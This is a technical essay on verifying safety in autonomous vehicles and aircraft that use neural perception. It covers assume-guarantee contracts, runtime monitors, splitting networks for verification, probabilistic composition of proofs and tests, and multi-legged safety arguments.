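The model never reaches an error when the network's estimates are perfect, but it can when they are arbitrary, so the algorithm has some estimates to exclude. Each command follows from three different estimates, so some wrong estimates are harmless. For example, a plane that starts in the centre and points straight ahead stays safe as long as the network keeps giving any of the three estimates that lead to "go straight".

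The controller and the plane together have 99 states in this model, and the assumption has 7. In the finest model, with 101 positions and 303 possible estimates, the controller and the plane have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation took 81.5 seconds on a laptop.

These assumptions refer only to the estimates, since the plane can't observe its true position. They are so small because the modelled plane starts from a known place and responds to every command in a fully predictable way. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the plane is, so the assumption can track the plane from the estimates alone. The 7 states are the 7 combinations of position and heading that the plane can reach. This tracking works only as long as wind or wet tyres don't push the real plane off the predicted path. A less predictable model would make more sequences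 unsafe. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption about estimates alone can be empty, in which case no sequence of estimates guarantees safety.

### Testing and monitoring the assumption

As with the 2 m bound in the car, proving that the network satisfies the assumption is infeasible. The researchers propose testing the network against the assumption or checking the assumption during operation.

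A second version of the assumption, computed for testing, also refers to the true position, which gives a separate requirement for each true state. If the plane is right of centre and heading right, only a left turn is safe, so the network must give one of the three estimates that lead to "turn left". One of these is correct and two are wrong but harmless. An engineer can take a picture with a known position and check whether the network's answer is among the three. A network that passes in every state satisfies the whole assumption, but a finite set of pictures can't establish that it passes in every state.

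The paper includes error rates from running the network on 11,108 images, and it treats errors in position and heading as independent. At these rates, a plane that is right of centre and heading right gets the correct estimate about 31% of the time and an acceptable one about 74% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore understate the network's safety, but about one estimate in four would still steer this plane into an error.

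The version based on estimates alone serves as a monitor that runs alongside the network and aborts the operation when the sequence of estimates violates the assumption. A separate model checker confirmed that the modelled plane with this monitor never violates either property. However, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, more slowly if the network is more accurate. The model also ends at the abort, so it doesn't describe how the plane comes to a safe stop. The monitor's output is only yes or no, whereas a calibrated monitor estimates how likely an assumption is to hold.

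### Later work on perception errors

A contract does not specify how dangerous a system becomes when the network violates the contract. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, therefore calculated the probability of straying too far from the centre line. They returned to TaxiNet and split its images by lighting. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

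They then modelled journeys of 40 time steps in which the plane has at least a 90% probability of starting on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The worst-case probability of an error was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. When they pooled all the images, as earlier work had done, the result was 31%, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. Any test of an assumption about a network therefore needs to record the conditions in which the test images were taken.

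Other researchers assume a limit on the perception error, as in the braking car example. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that proving safety then requires only this limit, not a model of the whole path from scene to estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for such "perception contracts". The contract must allow everything the real network does in the relevant part of the environment, and any network that stays within the contract must keep the system safe. Researchers have proved the second condition for lane-keeping cars, but they check the first only against data because the network and its surroundings are too complex for a proof. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for steering by camera, likewise gives hard safety guarantees only if its limit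 on the perception error is valid.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, observe that errors often depend on the system's state, for example because motion blur increases with speed. A single error bound has to cover the blurriest images, so the safety proof must allow for that much error in every state. They divide the possible states into M regions and estimate a separate bound for each from recorded journeys. If each bound fails with probability at most α/M, all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − α. Using more regions lets the bounds follow the error more closely, but each bound must then be more reliable, which tends to widen it. On a standard control problem in which a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, their bounds gave a much narrower range of possible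 positions than earlier methods.

All such bounds come from data collected in particular places. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with a move to a new environment by reporting both the minimum probability of safe behaviour if its model of the errors still fits and the confidence, based on new data, that the model does fit. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, found that papers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks, even for safety guarantees, where networks are common in the implementation.

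### Splitting one network into parts

Some useful statements concern only the network, for example that small changes to the pixels of a given photograph never change its label. Proving this does not require a model of the camera, and a verifier can examine every weight, but memory limits how large a network it can verify. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two leading verifiers, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, on image classifiers of increasing depth. Both ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card somewhere between 9 and 12 blocks of layers.

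CoVeNN cuts the network into consecutive parts and verifies one part at a time. At each cut, it needs a range for every number that passes from one part to the next. The earlier part guarantees these ranges, and the later part assumes them. Data flows in only one direction, so the reasoning is not circular. CoVeNN gives priority to cuts that few numbers cross and makes each part as large as the verifier can handle.

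The paper illustrates the search with a tiny network split into two parts, where the first part passes two numbers, p and q, to the second. The goal is to prove that the network's first output exceeds its second for every input in a given range.

CoVeNN begins with a rough calculation that p lies within ±5 and q within ±10. These ranges are certainly correct, but they are too wide to prove the second part safe. CoVeNN then searches for extreme values by trying sample inputs, and finds p within ±2 and q within ±4. Other inputs probably produce values outside these ranges, so it guesses ranges in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove this guess, but CoVeNN can use what it does prove to loosen the guess. For p ≥ −3, the verifier might prove only that p + 3 ≥ −1, which means that p ≥ −4. Loosening all the ranges in this way gives ±4 and ±7, and the proof succeeds with these.

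| Assumed range of p | Assumed range of q | Does the first part provably meet it? | Does the proof of the second part succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | ±10 | yes | no |
| ±4 | ±7 | yes | yes |
| ±3 | ±5 | no | yes |
| ±2 | ±4 | no | yes |

The weakest assumption, in the top row, is the easiest for the first part to meet but the hardest to prove the property from. In lower rows, the second part's task is easier because it has to handle fewer values, but the first part can no longer meet the assumption. The same trade-off applies to the distance error in the car, where any camera could meet a tolerance of 10 m, but no controller could work with an error that large.

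Sometimes no row has two yeses, even though the whole network has the desired property. For example, suppose p and q are always equal and the second part uses only their difference, which is therefore always zero. Separate ranges of ±4 for p and q would still allow a difference of 8. In such cases CoVeNN returns "unknown". It never reports a false property as proved if the underlying verifier is correct.

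Duong and colleagues tested seven networks with 20 to 110 layers and at most 706,000 parameters. Four classify small images, and three compress images and reconstruct them. Each network came with 20 statements about small changes to an image, making 140 problems, each with a one-hour limit.

| Method | Problems solved out of 140 |
|---|---|
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT | 95 |
| CoVeNN using αβ-CROWN | 59 |
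| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT, without refining the assumptions | 45 |
| NeuralSAT on the undivided network | 14 |
| αβ-CROWN on the undivided network | 11 |

Splitting the network into parts tripled the number of solved problems by itself, and refining the assumptions then doubled that number. CoVeNN split the 110-layer network into three parts and solved 13 of its 20 problems, while verifiers run on the whole network solved none. For 42 of the 140 problems, no method found an answer, so nobody knows whether the statements in those problems are true.

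The researchers deliberately chose networks too large for existing tools, so the sevenfold improvement doesn't carry over to smaller ones. In a separate test on classifiers with three to nine blocks, CoVeNN and undivided NeuralSAT each solved 20 of 30 problems. More refinement doesn't always help. CoVeNN solved 83 problems when it tightened the ranges of 64 neurons per round and 95 with 128 neurons, but at most 92 with 256, because the extra checks used up the time.

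### When two safety properties make incompatible demands

If two teams derive assumptions about the network for two safety properties, the network has to satisfy both, and this may be impossible.

Păsăreanu and colleagues derived one assumption for both taxiing properties, but their coarsest model is small enough to work out each property's assumption by hand. When the plane is right of centre and heading right, the 35° limit forbids a further right turn, which rules out three of the nine estimates. The 8 m limit forbids going straight, which rules out another three. The remaining three estimates satisfy both properties, so the two are compatible here.

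If both assumptions are the weakest possible, deriving them separately doesn't rule out any network that would give the system both properties. A network satisfies each assumption exactly when the system has the corresponding property, so it satisfies both exactly when the system has both properties.

Suppose a third team forbids left turns whenever the plane is right of centre, because service vehicles use the middle of the taxiway. The combined assumption then forbids all nine estimates when the plane is right of centre and heading right. It isn't empty, since it still accepts journeys that never reach this state. But a network gives some estimate for every picture, so in this state it must violate the assumption.

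Engineers can find such conflicts with a realisability check in which the network is the player. They run the assumptions side by side and delete each state in which no estimate is allowed. They then forbid every estimate that leads to a deleted state, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. If the starting state is deleted, no network can satisfy all the assumptions.

In the example, a plane that starts in the centre and points straight ahead passes the check. The network must avoid any estimate that would turn the plane right from there, which is stricter than what any of the three teams required. A plane that starts right of centre, heading right, fails the check. Retraining the network can't fix this, because the controller would break a rule even with perfect estimates. The engineers would have to change a requirement or give the controller another option, such as stopping.

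The check can miss a conflict because it treats the true state as the network's input, while a real network receives only the picture. A plane that is left of centre and heading left must turn right, and one that is right of centre and heading right must turn left. If the two produce the same picture on a dark night, the network gives the same estimate for both, and no estimate is acceptable in both cases. Engineers can search their test data for nearly identical pictures whose sets of acceptable estimates have nothing in common. A better camera or brighter lights might resolve such a conflict.

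Other conflicts arise only because a team assumed more than its proof needed. Suppose one team working on the braking car wants every distance estimate to be at least 2 m too low, as a safety margin. Another team, to prevent needless braking, requires that no estimate be more than 1 m too low. No network can do both. But the first team's proof only needs the estimate to reach 33 m before the true distance drops below 30 m, and an accurate estimate satisfies both that and the second team's requirement. Before anyone redesigns the car, it is worth replacing each assumption with the weakest one that still supports its proof.

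## Combining proofs, tests and trusted claims into one probability

In the braking car, the controller has a proof, the network that processes the camera images has only test results, and the brakes have a data sheet from their manufacturer. If all three contracts hold, the composition formula gives a contract for the whole car. But the tests leave some chance that the network breaks its contract, and the data sheet may overstate the brakes' performance, so engineers also want to know the probability that the whole car's contract holds. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that calculates a lower bound on this probability.

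### One scale for three kinds of evidence

The tool attaches two numbers to each contract. The first, p, is a lower bound on the probability that a random drive satisfies the contract. The second, c, is the confidence, which is the probability that the method used to find p gives a correct bound. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.999, the engineers can conclude that at least 95% of drives satisfy the contract, using a method that gives too high a bound in at most one in a thousand test campaigns.

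A proof gives p = 1 at any confidence level, provided the program that checks proofs accepts only valid ones. This probability applies to the model in the proof, and a real car may differ from it.

For a test campaign, a simulator runs n random drives and counts how many satisfy the contract. A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 turns the count into a lower bound, at confidence level c, on the probability p that a random drive satisfies the contract. When every drive passes, the bound is the value of p at which pⁿ, the chance of n passes in a row, equals 1 − c. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 passes without a failure give a bound of about 0.993. A bound of 0.9999 would take about 69,000 passes without a failure.

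For a trusted claim, the engineer enters p and c directly. Vin and colleagues allow this for contracts that are hard to prove or test but that an engineer has other reasons to believe, such as a supplier's specification. They also allow it as a placeholder, so that engineers can finish structuring an argument before they collect the evidence. A guessed 0.99 has the same effect on the result as a measured one, so the tool also prints an assurance case, a structured argument that lists the evidence under each claim and marks the trusted claims as assumed.

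A car can perform poorly and still have a high p, because a drive that violates the contract's assumption counts as satisfying the contract. Suppose the assumption holds on only 10% of drives, and the car breaks its guarantee on half of those. The contract fails on 5% of all drives, so p is 0.95, even though the car meets its guarantee only half the time when the assumption holds. If the assumption never holds, the guarantee is vacuous and p is 1. Readers therefore need to know how often the assumption holds to interpret p.

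### Adding up the doubts

Suppose two contracts hold on at least a share p₁ and a share p₂ of all drives. The first fails on at most 1 − p₁ of the drives and the second on at most 1 − p₂. The share on which at least one fails can't exceed the sum of these, and it is smaller if some drives break both contracts, because the sum counts those drives twice. Both contracts therefore hold on at least this share:

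1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is the **union bound**. Vin and colleagues prove that it is valid for composition, conjunction and merging.

For guarantees of 0.99 and 0.98, the lower bound on the probability that both contracts hold is 0.97. In 10,000 drives, the first contract fails on at most 100 and the second on at most 200, so at least 9,700 drives satisfy both. If the failures were independent, the result would be 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. If the first contract failed only on drives where the second also failed, the result would be 0.98.

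If ten guarantees each hold with probability 0.99, the union bound on the probability that all of them hold is 0.90, against 0.904 if the failures are independent. Assuming independence gains so little here that engineers have no good reason to risk being wrong about it. The gap is wider in large systems. For 100 guarantees at 0.99, the union bound is 0, which is uninformative, while independence would give about 0.37. To guarantee 0.99 for a system with 1,000 contracts using the union bound, each contract needs 0.99999.

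Safety engineers apply the same arithmetic to degrees of belief. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety arguments, multiplies the confidence in each claim if the claims are independent. When the reasoning steps are not strictly deductive, it adds up the doubts instead, which is safe but often very pessimistic. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both calculations to part of an argument that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each component with either calculation.

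Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard for claims about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. Nobody can run repeated trials of the future to measure how often criminals misuse a model, so these probabilities have to come from judgement. To make the judgements more reproducible, they used a panel of language models instead of human experts. They also point out that their result applies to arguments in which every component has to hold, and that several different arguments for one claim might do better.

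### Dependent failures and dependent evidence

The union bound holds however the failures are related. If snow blinds the camera and the laser on the same drives, fewer drives go wrong than if the sensors failed on different drives, so the bound still holds.

Vin and colleagues multiply the confidence levels, so two test campaigns at 99.9% confidence each give a combined result at 99.8%. They state that this assumes engineers obtain every piece of evidence independently. That is reasonable if each campaign draws its own random drives, but it can fail if both bounds come from the same drives.

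Allowing for this kind of dependence lowers the combined confidence very little unless the individual confidences are low or there are many of them. The union bound also applies to confidences, so two campaigns with confidences c₁ and c₂ have a combined confidence of at least c₁ + c₂ − 1, however they are related. For two campaigns at 99.9%, this bound is 0.998, while the product is 0.998001. For ten campaigns at 95%, the bound is 0.50 and the product is 0.60.

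A mistake common to both campaigns is more serious. If the simulator never shows low sun shining into the camera, for example, both campaigns miss every failure that glare would cause, and both bounds may be too high. The 99.9% covers only bad luck in drawing the sample, not errors in the simulator, so neither adding nor multiplying can correct for this mistake.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines evidence as independent if the underlying sources of information don't overlap, and distinguishes this from statistical independence. Each can occur without the other. A radar's failures may be statistically independent of a camera's even though the engineers measured both with the same faulty reference instrument. Conversely, two laboratories may work separately on two sensors that both fail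 in snow. The union bound holds even when failures are correlated, as they are in snow, but it doesn't correct for measurement errors from a shared instrument, which someone has to discover.

### Bounds measured in different situations

The union bound requires both probabilities to refer to the same population of drives. Suppose tests show that the perception contract holds on 99% of motorway drives and the braking contract on 98% of city drives. The sum 0.99 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.97 is not a valid lower bound on the probability that both contracts hold on either kind of road. The perception component might fail on 40% of city drives, and nobody has tested the brakes on a motorway.

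Averaging over all drives doesn't help either. If half of all drives are on motorways, the tests show only that the perception contract holds on at least 49.5% of drives and the braking contract on at least 49%. The union bound then gives a negative lower bound, so the tests don't guarantee that both contracts ever hold on the same drive.

Vin and colleagues therefore require both bounds to refer to the same distribution of drives. This requirement is strict because the distribution depends on the car as well as the roads. A controller that brakes later brings the car closer to other vehicles, so the camera takes different pictures. Vin and colleagues list as one advantage of their approach that engineers need to retest only the components that have changed. That works for proofs, but the test result for an unchanged camera carries over only if the new controller doesn't change the pictures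 the camera takes.

An experiment by Peper and colleagues shows how far a valid bound can be from the truth after such a change. A simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. They calculated from data on the estimation errors that the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 0.58. It always succeeded in four new sets of runs under the same conditions. They then added a constant offset to the estimates, different in each of ten environments, and the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

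The figure of 0.58 stayed the same throughout because it came from the old data. A second number, the confidence that the model of the errors fits the environment, was between 65% and 78% under the original conditions and zero in all ten shifted environments. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about gradual changes. Their confidence figure is also a median over all the agent's possible states, so the model may fit up to half of those states less well.

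### Splitting a claim into cases

Sometimes one kind of evidence covers some situations and another kind covers the rest. Suppose a proof shows that the distance error stays within 2 m on the 80% of drives that take place in clear weather. On the remaining 20%, tests show that it does so with a probability of at least 0.95. The combined probability is a weighted average:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99

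Applying the union bound directly to 1 and 0.95 would give 0.95. This is also true, but it doesn't account for how only a fifth of the drives depend on the tests.

Vin and colleagues call this operation **weak merge**. Its general formula is p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁)), where P(A₁) is the probability that the first contract's assumption holds, p₁ is the probability for drives where it holds, and p₂ is the probability for drives where it doesn't. The result is sensitive to P(A₁). In a region where only half of all drives have clear weather, the same proof and test result give a combined probability of 0.975. The remaining doubt is 0.025, two and a half times as large as before.

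The weak merge of two contracts assumes that at least one of their assumptions holds and guarantees only that at least one of their guarantees holds. If the two guarantees are identical, the merged contract keeps that guarantee in full. If a camera guarantees an error of at most 2 m in clear weather and a radar guarantees at most 3 m in fog, the weak merge guarantees only 3 m in either condition. Conjunction would keep the 2 m guarantee in clear weather. The weaker contract is still useful when the controller can tolerate a 3 m error.

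The formula for this rule was correct in both versions of the paper, but the earlier version's proof was flawed. It assumed that any drive satisfying one of the two contracts also satisfies their weak merge. That is false, because a foggy drive satisfies the clear-weather contract vacuously, however bad the distance estimate is. The revised proof uses the first contract only on drives where its assumption holds and the second only on the others.

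Engineers may not know P(A₁). When one of the contracts has a proof, the tool can sample instead. It draws a random situation and checks from the starting conditions whether the proof applies. If it does, the tool counts a pass without simulating; otherwise it runs the simulation. This works for conditions that are fixed at the start, such as the weather on a short drive, and it reserves simulation for situations the proof doesn't cover.

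### An emergency-braking system

The main case study in *ScenicProver* is a car that brakes automatically for the car ahead. Three sensors estimate the distance:

- The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide.
- The laser's manufacturer guarantees the same accuracy if the air is free of rain and snow.
- The camera system has no guarantee, although the engineers expect it to work well.

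The perception system uses the median of the three estimates. The median lies between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both accurate, the result is accurate whatever the camera reports. The researchers proved a statement about the median filter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used it to derive a guarantee for the whole perception system. Both manufacturers' conditions hold in about 35% of the situations in the study. For the rest, the researchers ran simulated drives.

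The researchers also proved in Lean that a safety filter in the control system commands full braking whenever the estimated distance is too short. They assumed, without testing the brakes, a 99% probability at 99.9% confidence that full braking slows the car by a set amount, because a manufacturer could establish such a figure separately. Another Lean proof shows that the car keeps its distance if all these contracts hold.

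| Claim | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error is at most 0.1 m, with a wide car ahead and clear air | trusted radar and laser claims, proof about the median | 100% |
| Distance error is at most 0.1 m in other situations | 197 failures in 3,643 simulated drives | at least 93.34% |
| Distance error is at most 0.1 m in any situation | weak merge of the two claims above | at least 95.59% |
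| Speedometer is correct | trusted | 100% |
| Car commands full braking when the estimated distance is too short | proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount | trusted | 99% |
| Gap stays above 5 m | proof and union bound | at least 94.59% |

The last figure, 94.59%, is 95.59% + 99% − 100%, and its confidence is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%. The top claim still assumes that neither the car nor the one ahead ever exceeds 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h), and that the car starts from a standstill with enough room in front. A drive at 50 km/h breaks the speed assumption and so satisfies the contract automatically, which means the 94.59% is not evidence of safety at that speed.

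Without splitting the situations, eight hours of simulation gave 91.55% at the same confidence. With the split, the tool passed that figure within 15 minutes and reached 94.59% after eight hours. Vin and colleagues describe this as a comparison with testing the system as a whole. But in their printed assurance cases, both analyses count a drive as a failure when the distance error exceeds 0.1 m, even if the car keeps its gap, and both subtract the same percentage point for the brakes. A test that measured the gap itself might give a higher figure than either, because many distance errors are harmless.

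The published counts also suggest that splitting the situations explains only a small part of the gain. If the radar and laser guarantees hold in the simulator, both analyses estimate the same failure rate, and the split only reduces the margin of error. With equal failure rates, the split would have produced a gain of about 0.2 percentage points. But the analysis without the split found 220 failures in 3,594 drives, or 6.1%, while the analysis with the split counted 197 failures in 5,519 drives, or 3.6%. Those 5,519 drives include 1,876 that it passed without simulating them. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference in failure rates.

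One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes violate the guarantees that the analysis assumes. The simulated radar is more likely to fail when the car ahead is narrower, and its failure probability may not drop to zero at 1.8 m. If so, the analysis with the split would have counted some failed drives as passes. Engineers could check this by simulating a few thousand situations that the proof is supposed to cover. A single perception failure in those simulations would show that a trusted claim is false in the simulator.

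### A drone beside a wall

The revised paper adds an example in which a drone inspects a corridor and must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor. The drone estimates its position both by satellite navigation, which is accurate to 0.3 m with good reception, and by combining a camera with motion sensors, which is accurate to 0.3 m in horizontal winds of up to 6 m/s. Both accuracy figures are trusted claims, and so is a description of how the drone responds to commands in moderate wind.

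The drone uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the wall or floor, and it limits its speed as it approaches. Proofs about these two steps, together with the trusted claims, show that it keeps its distance whenever reception is good and the wind stays within the limits. This covers 53% of the situations. Separate guarantees require the drone to make progress when it is far from the wall and floor, so a drone that only hovers would not pass.

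No simulated drone broke its contract. Testing the whole system for eight hours produced 1,752 successful flights, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability that a flight meets its contract, at 99.9% confidence. With the case split, the tool simulated 1,738 flights in the same time and counted another 1,980 as passes because the proof covered them. The total of 3,718 raises the lower bound to 99.81%, so the upper bound on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%.

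This is a cleaner demonstration than the braking study. The comparison tests the whole system, and the two campaigns are consistent with each other. All of the improvement comes from the extra passes, because doubling the number of passes in a campaign without failures halves the remaining doubt. But those 1,980 passes are only as reliable as the claims about navigation and wind.

### What the combined figure leaves out

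All the test results in *ScenicProver* come from simulation, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The braking study uses simple stand-ins for sensors. The "camera" reading, for instance, is the true distance plus a small random error, so the study doesn't include a neural network. Lean proofs about components work only for a limited set of operations, such as arithmetic, rounding, minimum and maximum, and some took considerable manual effort. The researchers plan to add methods for analysing neural networks and to apply the tool to a real system.

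The combined figure also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Of the 5.41 percentage points missing from the braking result, 4.41 come from perception and 1 comes from the trusted claim about the brakes. More simulation could reduce the perception part, but only down to the actual failure rate. Reducing the part from the brakes requires somebody to measure them.

A lower bound doesn't distinguish bad results from too few results. Eight passes in eight runs give a bound of only 0.42 at 99.9% confidence, and a long campaign in which more than half the runs failed could give the same figure. Herd and colleagues distinguish these cases by using three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r passes and s failures, belief is usually r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2).

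Eight passes without a failure give a belief of 0.8, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.2. For 89 passes and 9 failures, the numbers are 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. Both cases have the same expected probability of 0.9 under the usual starting assumption, but the engineers should run more tests in the first case and look for the cause of the failures in the second. The method has separate rules for combining independent and dependent evidence about the same claim, so engineers still have to determine which kind of evidence they have.

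Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, go further and argue against reducing different kinds of evidence to a single confidence score. Their research agenda concerns vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. The kinds of evidence they list, which they consider fundamentally different in strength, are formal proofs, statistical results, calibrated uncertainty, simulations, field observations and records of safety systems intervening. They want a theory that explains what each kind means, under which assumptions it stays valid and how several kinds together support a claim about the whole system.

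That is a fair objection to quoting 94.59% by itself, but it applies less to the tool, which prints the evidence and assumptions along with the number. A regulator who requires a minimum probability of keeping the gap also needs a single figure, and the union bound at least produces one by a rule anyone can check.

According to Zheng and colleagues, much of the theory is still missing. Assume-guarantee reasoning needs better foundations for components that are right only with some probability. There is also no general account of how uncertainty should pass from one component to the next, particularly where a network's output becomes a list of objects and relations. If the perception component leaves a pedestrian off that list, a planner can reason correctly from a wrong description of the street. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each component to pass on its output together with its assumptions,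 its uncertainty and the conditions under which the output is valid. When combining probabilistic guarantees, engineers would also have to keep the assumptions about where the inputs came from.

Updates are another open problem. Zheng and colleagues want rules for deciding which claims a company must re-establish after it replaces the AI model in its cars, so that it doesn't have to recertify the whole car. They also note that a change in driving conditions may invalidate the tests behind a safety threshold, leaving the company without the evidence to show that the car is safe, even if it is as safe as before.

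## Several arguments for the same claim, and the assumptions they share

The union bound applies when a claim needs all of its contracts to hold. Engineers can also use redundancy by providing several protective layers or arguments, each meant to be enough on its own. The claim then fails only if all of them fail, so two mediocre layers might protect as well as one excellent layer, but only if they rarely fail together.

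Suppose the braking car can detect a stopped lorry with its camera or its radar, and either detection triggers the brakes. Both sensors use the same clock. The clock is wrong with probability 0.05, and then neither layer works. With a correct clock, each layer independently misses the lorry with probability 0.1. One layer alone fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and both fail with probability

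0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.0595

An engineer who measured each layer's failure rate separately and multiplied the two would get 0.145², or about 0.021, which is roughly a third of the true figure. The error grows with the number of layers:

| Layers | Probability that all fail | Product of the separate failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.0595 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.0510 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.000000004 |

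Extra layers reduce only the part of the risk that doesn't come from the clock, so the total never falls below 0.05.

Layers can also fail together when they share no parts. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, so that the versions could check each other. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that such versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had offered a theoretical explanation a year earlier, that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

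For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two versions developed separately fail together on 0.01% of all inputs, 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

### A proof and a test campaign for the same system

Safety engineers apply the same idea to arguments. A 1997 British defence standard suggested supporting claims about safety-critical software with both logical proof and statistical testing, and the safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument for its protection software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe both examples and calculate how much confidence a second leg can add.

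If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble real demands. Suppose they are only 99% sure of that assumption, and cautiously treat the claim as false if the assumption is false. Their doubt about the claim then rises from 1% to about 2%. More testing could reduce the doubt that comes from the limited number of tests, but not the 1% that comes from the assumption.

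A second leg can reduce that remaining doubt if its assumption might be true when the first leg's is false. Suppose the tests would leave 10% doubt even if they were representative, and each leg's assumption is false with probability 0.1. The doubt is then 19% with the tests alone and 10% with a proof alone. With both, it is 1.9% if the assumptions are independent, but 10%, the same as with the proof alone, if they are always true or false together.

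*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models such an argument more fully. The claim is again that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

- In the testing leg, engineers run the system on thousands of simulated demands and see no failures. They rely on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each response was right. A faulty oracle can miss failures.
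- In the proof leg, a verifier shows that the system matches its specification. This says little about safety if the specification is wrong.

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one uncertain quantity to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first. Arrows run from the specification to the oracle and to the system's failure rate, since people who misunderstood what the system should do may have made the same mistake in the specification, the oracle and the system itself. The test result depends on the oracle and the failure rate, and the verification result depends on the specification and the failure rate.

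If the oracle is correct, a system with failure probability s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If the specification is correct, a perfect system nearly always passes verification and an imperfect one rarely does. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. An expert supplies the starting probabilities, and Bayes' theorem gives the doubt that remains after the system passes both testing and verification.

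In the paper's most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. But the starting probabilities are unusually favourable. The specification is wrong with probability 0.35 and the oracle with probability 0.5, yet both are wrong with probability only 0.1, compared with 0.175 if they were independent. The expert therefore believes that a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle less likely. The text reports a positive covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities that produce the 0.045 have a covariance of −0.075.

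The paper's formula shows how much this matters. The table changes only how often the specification and the oracle are wrong together, and leaves everything else in the example as it was:

| Relation between the two errors | Probability that both are wrong | Doubt after both legs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, as in the example | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| None | 0.175 | 0.069 |
| Positive | 0.25 | 0.091 |

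A positive relation seems the most realistic of the three, and Littlewood and Wright expect one. In another of their examples, which has a positive relation, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, the tests alone leave 0.074, and the two together leave 0.062. The proof therefore removes only about a sixth of the doubt that remains after testing.

In the paper's most extreme comparison, the specification is wrong with probability 0.2 and the verifier makes no mistakes when the specification is correct. The final doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as large, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

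### How a successful proof can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good news from a second leg reduces confidence in the claim. In the clearest one, the expert's confidence changes as follows:

| | No proof | Successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.01% | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 96.71% |

The proof helps if it is the only evidence, but it does harm if the tests have already succeeded, because of what this expert believes beforehand. The expert is 99.97% sure that the specification is correct and, if it is, expects about 1% of such systems to be perfect, 79% to have faults but still meet the claim, and 20% to be too unreliable to meet it. The verifier passes 88% of perfect systems but only about one imperfect system in 200,000.

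Verification succeeds only about 0.85% of the time when the specification is correct, because almost every system has some fault, but it is assumed to always succeed when the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong, which makes it strong evidence of a wrong specification. This expert thinks a wrong specification usually comes with both an unreliable system and a wrong oracle, which would have missed the system's failures in the tests.

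Without any tests, the proof still does more good than harm, because it rules out nearly all of the unreliable systems that could occur with a correct specification. The tests rule out the same systems, so after the tests the proof adds almost nothing except evidence that the specification is wrong. It raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

Tests can have this effect even when no proof is involved. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower the expert's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because so many successes make the expert suspect the oracle.

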